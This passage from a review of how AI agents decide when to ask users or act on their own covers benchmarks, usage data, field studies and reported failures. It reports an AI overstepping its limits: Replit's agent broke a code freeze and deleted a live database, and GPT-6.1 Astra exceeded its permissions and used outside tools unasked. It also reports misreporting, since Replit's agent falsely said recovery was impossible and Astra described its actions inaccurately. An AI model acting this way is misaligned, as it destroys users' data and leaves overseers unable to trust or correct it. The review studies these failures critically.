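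Calculating the best plan for every combination of tasks soon becomes impractical, so Wang and colleagues solve the problem exactly only for each task alone and for each pair. This gives the extra cost of two tasks sharing one person instead of each having its own. For example, if the person is available half the time and neither task can proceed without an answer, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average. With a delay cost of 1 per period, the extra cost is 2. Their Pairwise Coordination Policy adds these extra costs to the cost of each task alone and chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total.

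| Policy | Average excess over the lowest possible cost |
|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% |
| Each agent ignores the others | 1.24% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% |
| Work, search once, then ask | 43.1% |
| Always ask, random order | 58.8% |

These figures come from 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Most of the reduction in cost compared with the simple rules comes from weighing each agent's own options properly, since agents that ignored one another did nearly as well as the full policy. Taking the other agents into account matters more when there are more tasks. With 48 tasks, the full policy's cost was 12.1% lower than when agents ignored one another.

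The researchers also had the model gpt-6.1-sol carry out purchasing tasks in sets of four. The agents extracted quotes, worked out delivered prices and searched old documents for an unstated delivery deadline, all without mistakes. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with agents that ignored one another. This was close to the predicted 9.4%, though savings varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the two policies cost the same.

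The perfect record does not measure the model's own judgement of when to ask, because the policy determined when it asked. The agents also could not act on a guess. The study therefore measures how well a policy avoids delay, unlike the other tests, which measure how well an agent avoids mistakes.

### Facts, decisions and patient users

Nearly all of these experiments treat a question as a request for a fact that the user has and the agent lacks. Proactive dialogue is broader, because the system also proposes its own decisions. In the flight test by Dong and colleagues, the agent sees which flights a user chose in five earlier rounds, may ask multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and then picks one of three new flights. It never tells the user which flight it favours or why. If it said it had picked the direct flight because the user had always flown direct, the user could reply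 that they were paying for themselves this time, which the agent might not have thought to ask about.

*AGENTABSTAIN* comes closer, because an agent has to point out conflicting instructions or evidence. But Liu and colleagues score the agent's final response, so a refusal and a helpful question earn the same credit. The test doesn't measure whether the person and the agent could have agreed on another plan and completed the task.

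The simulated users are also easier to deal with than people. In the tests by Gulati and colleagues, the user supplies the missing detail in full and is always correct. Vijayvargiya and colleagues take every answer from the complete report, although the person who wrote a real report might have forgotten the details or never known them. The strict customer used by Deng and colleagues ignores vague questions but doesn't give wrong answers. The person in the model by Wang and colleagues is often unavailable but always answers correctly when present. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, however many the agent has already asked.

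If answers were less reliable, asking would be worthwhile over a narrower range, as in the LookOut example. Errors would matter even more if the agent proposed a decision instead of requesting a fact, since participants in the errands experiment approved flawed plans as readily as sound ones. But people can also volunteer information that a program answering only the question would leave out. Someone asked for their T-shirt size might add that the shirt is a present and has to arrive by Friday.

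## What usage records, field studies and surveys show

People at work, unlike the simulated users in those tests, can ignore an agent's question, interrupt the agent before it asks, or change a setting so it stops asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 to describe how people share control with the company's Claude models. Other researchers followed small groups who used a proactive daily planner for two weeks or a proactive code reviewer for five days.

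### Who stops a coding agent

Most of Anthropic's detail comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes, edits and runs software. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic measured its work in turns, which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026.

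Experienced users gave the agent more freedom than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Approved everything automatically | About 20% of sessions (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% of sessions (users with 750 sessions) |
| Interrupted the agent | 5% of turns (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% of turns |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

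Experience is a plausible cause, but not the only possible one. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, and people who disliked it had probably left. Heavy users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. They still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the logs don't record whether they were watching.

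Claude Code also stopped of its own accord. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic grouped the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
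| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Here the agent stopped to let the user choose between approaches nearly three times as often as it stopped to clarify a vague request, the problem covered by the tests with shortened instructions. Offering a choice is closer to negotiating a decision.

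In 32% of their interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something. Like the apprentices with the water pump, they knew something the other side didn't. In some of these cases, the agent probably should have asked a question. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Privacy rules prevent Anthropic's staff from inspecting the sessions, so the company relied on Claude to classify people's reasons for stopping Claude. Nobody knows how many turns in Claude Code needed a question and didn't get one, unlike in studies where researchers shorten the requests themselves and know what is missing. The log also doesn't show whether a question, such as which database to use, saved a week's work or bothered someone who didn't care. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

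Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent was also getting better over this period, so these figures don't show that intervening less improved the results. In addition, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

### Agents that other companies build

Anthropic's second source is its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. Anthropic can see individual actions there but can't link them into sessions. Claude estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when none was. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise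 agents least closely on the tasks that offer the most chances for error.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million, and the averages don't show whether anyone approved them. Almost half the sample was software engineering. Code is unusually easy to test and undo, so habits that work in software engineering may be unsafe in medicine or finance.

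Anthropic also cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that the agents organisations deploy tend to be simple and work under human supervision.

### What a high approval rate means

*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Careful and careless users could both produce that figure. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions and seven of them are harmful. A careful user refuses exactly those seven, while a careless user who refuses seven at random stops, on average, only 7% of the harmful ones. Telling these users apart requires knowing which actions were harmful. He and colleagues knew which plans were flawed in the errands experiment, and they found that people trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones.

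The programmer Simon Willison argued on his weblog in August 2026 that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not behave safely. He preferred Claude Code's auto mode, in which software tries to block dangerous actions without constantly asking the user, although he noted that it doesn't catch everything.

Anthropic likewise opposes rules that require people to approve every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. It prefers that people monitor the agent and be able to step in. The errands experiment gives some support to its doubts about approval. But Anthropic sells agents and benefits when they run with fewer stops, and its figures don't compare failures under the two kinds of supervision. Monitoring also works only if the person can intervene in time, which is possible when an agent spends 40 minutes editing files but not when it sends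 a payment.

### A planner that starts the conversation

*Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 12 graduate students said to a proactive agent over 14 days in October 2024. The agent, PITCH, ran on GPT-4 in the workplace chat program Slack. It asked the students about their plans every morning and how the day had gone every evening, which made 336 conversations in total. One version of the agent had the same general goal every day, while the other switched between specific goals, such as mindfulness or undisturbed work, and steered the conversation towards them. Each student used each version for a week.

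| Average share of a student's turns | Same goal | Changing goals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left a message unanswered | 24.8% | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| Accepted a suggestion | 6.6% | 10.5% | 8.6% |
| Refused a suggestion | 1.2% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Proposed something different | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Students accepted suggestions more than three times as often as they refused them. The version with changing goals got more acceptances but three times as many refusals. Abbas and colleagues think this was because its suggestions were more varied and fitted the student's situation less reliably.

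Some negotiations went well. PITCH suggested that one student take a five-minute mindfulness break before a meeting. The student replied that another meeting ended just before it, so PITCH proposed a few deep breaths between the two. The student agreed and reported that evening that it had helped.

Another student had a migraine on a day when PITCH's goal was undisturbed work. PITCH expressed sympathy, then asked three more times when the student could schedule a session, until the student said no. It changed its proposal each time, as a negotiating partner should, but only by moving the hour. Its replies never addressed whether the student should be planning such work at all. Kaur and colleagues make a similar criticism, that mixed-initiative systems can adjust a plan without detecting that its purpose no longer fits.

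Students explained 39% of their refusals with some background, such as a deadline. An agent that offered only "yes" and "no" buttons would have lost this information.

PITCH replied to every message immediately, so students who split an answer across several messages got a new question before they had finished. It also always sent the last message, even after a student had said "bye" twice. This may account for some of the 109 conversations in which students left the final message unanswered. Abbas and colleagues warn that such behaviour could teach people to ignore an agent to keep it quiet.

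More seriously, PITCH promised reminders it couldn't send. One student asked it to remember a task for the next day, and it agreed. When the student asked about it then, PITCH replied that nobody had mentioned a task. The dialogue created a failure, because a student who trusts such a promise may stop keeping track of the task. Under Levesque and colleagues' theory of joint commitment, a partner who can't do its part has to say so, but PITCH did this only some of the time.

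The students had volunteered to try a productivity agent, and all but one studied computer science. PITCH advised them about their day but took no actions for them, so they could ignore it at little risk. People may respond differently to an agent that is about to act for them.

### Help inside a code editor

For *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a proactive feature called ProAIDE to Fleet, a code editor from the software company JetBrains. ProAIDE offered to improve the quality of a developer's code at three moments: after the developer gave the editor's AI assistant an unclear instruction, after they declined an edit the assistant had proposed, and after they made a commit, which records a finished piece of work in the project's history. In a design close to Notification, a small notice appeared, and the developer could open the suggestion,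 dismiss the notice or ignore it.

Fifteen professional developers used ProAIDE on their normal work for five days in May and June 2025. It made 229 offers.

| Moment | Offers | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% |
| After an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% |
| After a declined edit | 39 | 31% |

Developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a declined edit, and one said the offers felt "like advertisement". Kuo and colleagues conclude that people are most open to help at natural breaks in their work. The difference between commits and unclear instructions could easily be due to chance. The difference between commits and declined edits is more convincing, but a few developers could account for much of it because all the offers appeared on only 18 machines.

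These figures count opened suggestions, not accepted changes. A refusal may also have nothing to do with the suggestion. In sessions with seven other developers before the trial, people often turned suggestions down because they were switching tasks.

Developers may also welcome help most at a time when it is less useful. A review after a commit can still catch a careless mistake, but it comes too late to save work that started from a misunderstanding. Gulati and colleagues found that on short tool-use tasks, agents benefited from learning a missing goal only if they learned it early. A question could help most when an instruction is unclear, but developers opened slightly fewer than half of the offers ProAIDE made at that point.

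Developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to accept or copy suggested code when ProAIDE had started the conversation, compared with 101.4 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed help fits better with what people are thinking. As with Codellaborator, people may also have checked the code less. The measure covers only code that developers accepted or copied, so it can't show how quickly they recognised a bad suggestion. The statistical test is also hard to interpret because it is meant for paired measurements. The reported effect size fits 33 pairs, but there were 33 conversations of one kind and 50 of the other.

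Developers had many complaints about ProAIDE. It sometimes summarised a commit and presented the summary as advice, and one developer had to undo its changes and paste them in by hand because it had put them in the wrong place. Others objected that it misunderstood code that was repetitive for a good reason. But one developer said it had warned that loading a file might cause an error, which they had missed while following a guide. Unrequested help caught a mistake in that case, but the study didn't measure how often this happened or how many new mistakes the suggestions introduced.

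### Fewer suggestions, and simulated developers

*ProAIDE* used fixed rules to time its interventions. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a filter that used records of developers' behaviour to hold back badly timed code suggestions. Before the filter was introduced, developers accepted 18.4% of 2,319 suggestions. Afterwards, it held back 768 of 2,190 suggestions, and developers accepted 34.2% of the rest.

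Removing unwanted suggestions can account for only part of the increase. Even if the filter had held back only suggestions that developers would have refused, acceptance would have risen to only about 28%. The rest of the increase may have come about because developers paid more attention to suggestions when they saw fewer of them, or because they were doing different work in the second period. A comparison group without the filter would have helped to separate these explanations.

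*An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) compared records of real developers' activity with records generated by language models. The simulated developers differed substantially from the real ones in the variety and timing of their behaviour and in how they explored the code. Simulated records could not replace real ones for training an assistant, but training on them first helped when training on real records followed. This suggests that simulations like the company game can be useful if researchers follow them with data from people.

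### What people say they want

In 2020, Meurisch and colleagues studied what users expect from proactive systems. Kaur and colleagues cite that study, among others, to support their claim that proactive help often fits poorly with how people's understanding develops. Abbas and colleagues cite other studies, which found that people wanted productivity assistants to make suggestions, but that office workers didn't want long conversations because they were short of time.

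The developers who tried ProAIDE disagreed about nearly every aspect of its behavior. One wanted a review to start automatically after every commit. Another disliked dismissing the notices but wanted the chat to open without asking after a failed edit, although developers in earlier sessions had found it intrusive when the chat opened by itself. Some wanted detailed comments, and one wanted no explanations at all. A single default for when to ask and how much to explain would therefore annoy some of them, which is an argument for letting users choose their own settings.

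People's ratings of an assistant also differed from how they used it. Only four of the 15 developers rated ProAIDE's suggestions as reliable, and seven felt comfortable accepting them. Yet ten said the feature helped them finish tasks faster, and eight developers kept using it after the required five days. An assistant can be useful even if people don't trust many of its suggestions, as long as they can easily spot and discard the bad ones.

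*On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between developers' ratings of an assistant and their use of its code. During a software project, one group used a proactive assistant that gave advice, improved their prompts and asked follow-up questions. A second group used an assistant that added context to their requests, and a control group used an ordinary one. Developers rated the proactive assistant best on helpfulness, frustration and productivity. They criticized the assistant that added context but used more of the code it generated, so a designer who looked only at code use would have chosen a version that developers disliked. Neither measure shows whether the code was correct.

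### What developers tell their models to do

Developers of language models also publish rules on how their models should share decisions with users. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes between pursuing the wrong goal and making mistakes while pursuing the right one. To avoid the wrong goal, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". To limit mistakes, it should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within its bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that an agent should fill in details that its instructions leave out, while taking care over its real-world effects.

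Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks and to raise problems without being asked. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the broader approach behind Claude's training, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules. They think rules make more sense when mistakes would be so severe that people need to be able to predict what the model will do. They also warn that excessive caution has drawbacks, and they want Claude not to undermine people with the proper authority who tell it to stop an action.

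| Situation | OpenAI's stated aim | Anthropic's stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| A request leaves something out | Fill in details, and ask where an action depends on assumptions about the user's goal | Ask if the task is ambiguous |
| The model has doubts | Express uncertainty | Recognise the uncertainty and raise it unprompted |
| An action could do harm | Control side effects and stay within bounds | Use judgement, with firm rules where errors would be severe |

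Both companies leave much to the model's judgement. "As appropriate" sets no threshold like the one in Horvitz's calculation, so two models could follow the same rule while one asked five times as many questions. This makes it hard to say when a model has broken the rule, except in extreme cases. Claude Code's default permission requests are much stricter because they don't depend on the model noticing that it might be wrong, but users can turn them off.

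These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, but not how often the models comply. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they describe, and say that Anthropic will disclose differences, for example in its system cards, which are its published reports on its models. OpenAI has published prompts for testing its models against the Model Spec, and introduced these prompts in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

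In *AGENTABSTAIN*, an independent test, models often acted when they should have held back. Both companies' rules would favour asking or holding back on the test's ambiguous and contradictory requests, but Liu and colleagues didn't score models against those rules, so their results measure compliance only indirectly.

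## Reported failures of assistants that misjudged when to ask

Benchmarks can count how often a model acts when it should hold back, but they can't show the consequences for a real calendar or database. A few documented failures do show them, along with where a question would have helped and where it would have made no difference. People reported these failures because they were embarrassing or expensive, so they don't indicate how often assistants fail.

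### Clippit and the prototype behind it

In January 1997, Microsoft shipped Office 97 with the Office Assistant, a cartoon character, usually the paperclip Clippit, that answered questions about the software and offered unsolicited tips. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013) describes the research behind it, which began at Microsoft in 1993 and produced a prototype for Excel.

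To test how well people could do the assistant's job, one study had Excel experts watch a user's screen from a separate room, without knowing the task, and type advice that the user believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but seldom with confidence, and their wrong guesses did harm. Users took the advice seriously and started trying the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and sent more advice on the wrong problem. With practice, they offered less advice, split it into small steps, and began it with phrases such as "if you are trying to do x".

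An assistant that learns from its users' reactions could make the same mistake, because users can follow a suggestion they didn't want.

The prototype used a Bayesian network, a model of how hidden causes, such as needing help, make visible events more or less likely. Suppose users would welcome help 10% of the time. When they would welcome it, they pause 60% of the time and have just searched through several menus 50% of the time. When they wouldn't, those figures are 20% and 10%. A pause alone raises the probability that help is welcome to 25%. A pause after a menu search raises it to 62.5%, if the two clues are otherwise independent. The prototype also gave older actions less weight and allowed for the chance that something unrelated had distracted the user.

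When the probability passed a threshold that the user had set, a small window offered help. The window had a slider that let the user choose to be interrupted more or less often. If the user ignored the window, it showed an apology and disappeared. The prototype didn't offer help again until its estimate of the most likely problems had changed.

Little of this reached the product.

| | Excel prototype | Office Assistant |
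|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of user goals in each program |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns of actions over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| User's skill | Kept in a lasting profile | Ignored |
| User's words and actions | Analysed together | Analysed separately |
| Unrequested help | When the probability passed the user's threshold | When a simple rule applied |

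The Office Assistant used probabilistic inference only after a user had asked for help. Horvitz recounts in *Lumiere Project* that the Office team added a fairly simple set of rules to make the character appear with tips. When his group heard of the plan, they worried that it would distract people and hoped that later versions would use their probabilistic method instead.

Clippit's failure is poor evidence against weighing probabilities and consequences before interrupting, since the part of Clippit that interrupted users weighed neither. Nor is it evidence that the prototype would have succeeded. Horvitz had an obvious interest in the comparison, and neither account reports a trial of the prototype's timing against the Office rules. Even human experts had misjudged what users needed, so the prototype might have too.

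The usual explanation for why people disliked Clippit so much is bad timing, which fits the study with the hidden experts, since it showed how harmful an unwanted tip could be. Swartz, in *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, combined theoretical work with qualitative and quantitative studies and found that people's responses also depended on how they or the system labelled the agent, whether it appeared as a character, and whether it followed social etiquette or told jokes. Clifford Nass, quoted in BBC Science Focus' *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant*, thought that people judged Clippit as they would a person, and that a person who behaved like that would be hateful. His account is compatible with Swartz's findings, but it is an interpretation, not a measurement. People might still have disliked Clippit somewhat if its timing had been better.

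Asking another question would not have helped here, because the tips were themselves unneeded questions. With the values from the LookOut example, an assistant that is only 10% sure someone wants help should wait, because waiting has an expected value of 0.74 and asking has an expected value of 0.62. Each needless tip does little harm, but people who write letters all day see many of them.

### Agents that rearranged meetings

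Electric Elves made the opposite mistake. A group at the University of Southern California built this system around 2000 and gave each member an agent called Friday. Friday tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings when the user was running late, ordered lunch, and offered its user as a speaker when a research meeting needed one. Friday could be wrong about where people were and what they intended, but it could not keep asking them.

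According to *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011), the early version recorded about a dozen facts about each decision, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to learn two decision trees (sequences of tests that lead to a choice), one to choose the action and the other to choose whether to ask.

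Early tests went well. Then Friday asked users who didn't reply, and it waited indefinitely while their colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers gave it a limit of five minutes, after which it decided by itself. That improved matters until the system ran around the clock and produced these failures:

| What Friday did | Reported cause | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a meeting with the division director | It generalised too far from its examples | Weighing how much a wrong cancellation would matter |
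| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The time limit forced a choice | Postponing the meeting to give the user longer to answer |
| Postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It followed a learned rule and ignored the nuisance to others | One longer postponement |
| Volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give | It generalised from a few examples after the time limit ran out | More time for him to answer |

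In the cases of the weekly meeting and the presentation, Friday gave its user five minutes to decide. Both went wrong because Friday was allowed to treat the lack of a reply as permission to act.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that choosing once between asking and acting was too rigid. They replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that sets who may decide, for how long, and what happens if they don't decide in time. In the strategy H(5)A, for example, the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides alone. D stands for a change to the arrangements that gives more time to decide, such as postponing a meeting.

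To compare strategies, the agent needs estimates of how good each party's decision would be, how soon the person is likely to reply, how much harm waiting does, and the harm and benefit of a postponement. Suppose a meeting is due to start and Friday is uncertain whether its user is coming. The user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's guess is worth 4. The user has a 50% chance of answering after five minutes, a 40% chance of answering after 20, and a 10% chance of not answering at all. Keeping colleagues waiting subtracts 1 for five minutes but 8 for 20. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes subtracts 2.

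| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Friday decides at once | 4.0 |
| Ask, wait 20 minutes, then decide | 4.9 |
| Ask, wait five minutes, then decide | 6.0 |
| Ask, wait five minutes, postpone, wait 15 more, then decide | 6.9 |

Postponing is better because the colleagues can do something else in the meantime. If the user answers after 20 minutes, the group has waited five minutes before the postponement and five after the new starting time, for a total penalty of 4 instead of 8.

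Unlike LookOut's calculation, this one includes the burden on other people. Friday did it with a Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions in sequence when their results are uncertain. Scerri and colleagues report that over several months Friday made many thousands of decisions about who should be in control, and that these were consistently sensible. Tambe and Pynadath both built and used the system, so this is not an independent assessment.

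Some users still wanted a guarantee that Friday would leave certain decisions to them. The researchers therefore added safety constraints that let users forbid or require particular actions, regardless of which action Friday calculated to be best.

### Rules written by hand

In the following years, the American defence research agency DARPA funded two large office assistants: CALO, led by SRI International, and RADAR, built by Carnegie Mellon University. Both used hand-written cost-benefit rules to set their level of initiative. Such rules are easy to inspect and do not need the months of training data that Friday's decision trees would have needed to get special cases right.

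The weakness of such rules is that they usually record the result of weighing the harms but not the harms themselves. In the example of the late user, a designer might reasonably write, "If there is no answer in five minutes, postpone." Suppose the other person at the meeting has a train to catch, which raises the harm of postponing from 2 to 5. The expected value of that strategy falls from 6.9 to 5.4, and Friday should decide after five minutes, but the rule would still postpone. Its author could add exceptions for travellers and job interviews, but an assistant moved to a hospital or a law firm would face situations that nobody in the original office had thought of.

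Clippit's tips had this problem on a far larger scale, because one set of rules had to suit both beginners and experts. Fixed rules work better as prohibitions. A rule such as "Never cancel a meeting with the director without asking" will sometimes cause a needless question, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate how harmful a mistake or an interruption would be, and it would have prevented Friday's most awkward mistake.

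### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using Replit's coding agent to build an application from instructions in ordinary language. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The agent had instructions that covered the situation. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. Screenshots he published also mention a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The accounts place his eleven warnings in capital letters in different contexts. SaaStr connects them with the freeze, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his remark about them after describing how the agent filled a database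 with 4,000 fictional people. Both report that he had told the agent not to change code without permission.

It is less clear why the agent went ahead. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked in response to empty database queries. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and this agent was unreliable even about simpler things, such as whether Lemkin could restore the data. It told him he could not, but he then did. He told Fortune that he now knew better and would have challenged the claim.

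If the empty queries did trigger the deletion, they also gave the agent a good reason to ask first. A query can come back empty because the data is missing or because the query is wrong, and Lemkin could have helped to find out which. He would almost certainly have refused to let the agent delete anything. He had also never imagined that his test version and his live application shared one database. If the agent had told him "this will erase your live customer records", he would have discovered the misunderstanding in time.

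But Lemkin had already asked for exactly this conversation, so the problem was not the lack of a better question or of a rule about when to ask one. Repeating the instruction did not help either. According to The Register, the agent broke a freeze again on 20 July, seconds after Lemkin posted that there was no way to enforce one.

Dialogue can prevent a failure when the system is unsure and asks, because the person can then supply the missing fact. It helps much less when the system is confidently wrong. Suppose that wrongly deleting a database is as bad as 10,000 needless questions. By Horvitz's rule, an agent should then delete without asking only if it is more than 99.99% sure. The rule makes an agent that is 90% sure ask first, but it doesn't stop one that wrongly puts the probability at 99.999% or one that never makes the calculation. Friday had likewise learned that it could make such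 decisions by itself when it cancelled the director's meeting.

An agent that disregards instructions is a harder case still, because it may also disregard an instruction to ask first, so the check has to come from outside its instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve recovery, and add a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing the code. Replit's documentation now describes an agent that reads live data through a read-only copy, a limit that holds whether or not the agent recognises a reason to ask.

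The planning mode lets people negotiate safely, though SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Replit's *September 19, 2025* (2025), a page of release notes, announced another control, a choice of four autonomy levels ranging from carrying out a list of tasks to planning with complete independence. Users can choose how much to delegate, but this protects them only as far as the software keeps the agent within the chosen level.

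Software can also require confirmation before an irreversible action, so that the agent does not decide whether to ask. People who approve most requests, as Claude Code's users do, might still approve this one without reading it, so the prompt should state exactly what will be lost.

### A model that went beyond its task

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests it tended to exceed its permissions without checking back for instructions, and in some it also described its actions inaccurately.

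Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services without asking, even where this could be unsafe. None of these reports gives rates or describes a single task in full, so readers can't tell how often the model failed to recognize a limit and how often it recognized one and carried on. A model that can't tell where its permission ends might improve if it asked more questions or received clearer instructions, but one that recognizes the limit and carries on needs different training, or limits it can't override.

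The inaccurate reports are a separate problem, and perhaps a worse one for anyone who supervises agents. People who let an agent work and step in when something goes wrong need to know what it has done, and they have no reason to step in if its report leaves out an unauthorised step. In the Replit case, the agent also made a false statement about recovery after the damage, which could have made the damage permanent.

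OpenAI found these problems in testing before release and prevented harm to customers by withholding the model, not by having it negotiate with them. The tests also showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete. Jain told the Journal that it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The paired tasks in *AGENTABSTAIN* test for the same balance.

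According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will look for the cause, keep the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Rewarding only completed tasks would encourage a model to continue without permission, while rewarding every pause would bring back the laziness. The reward would also have to depend on records of what the model did, because its own reports also failed the tests.
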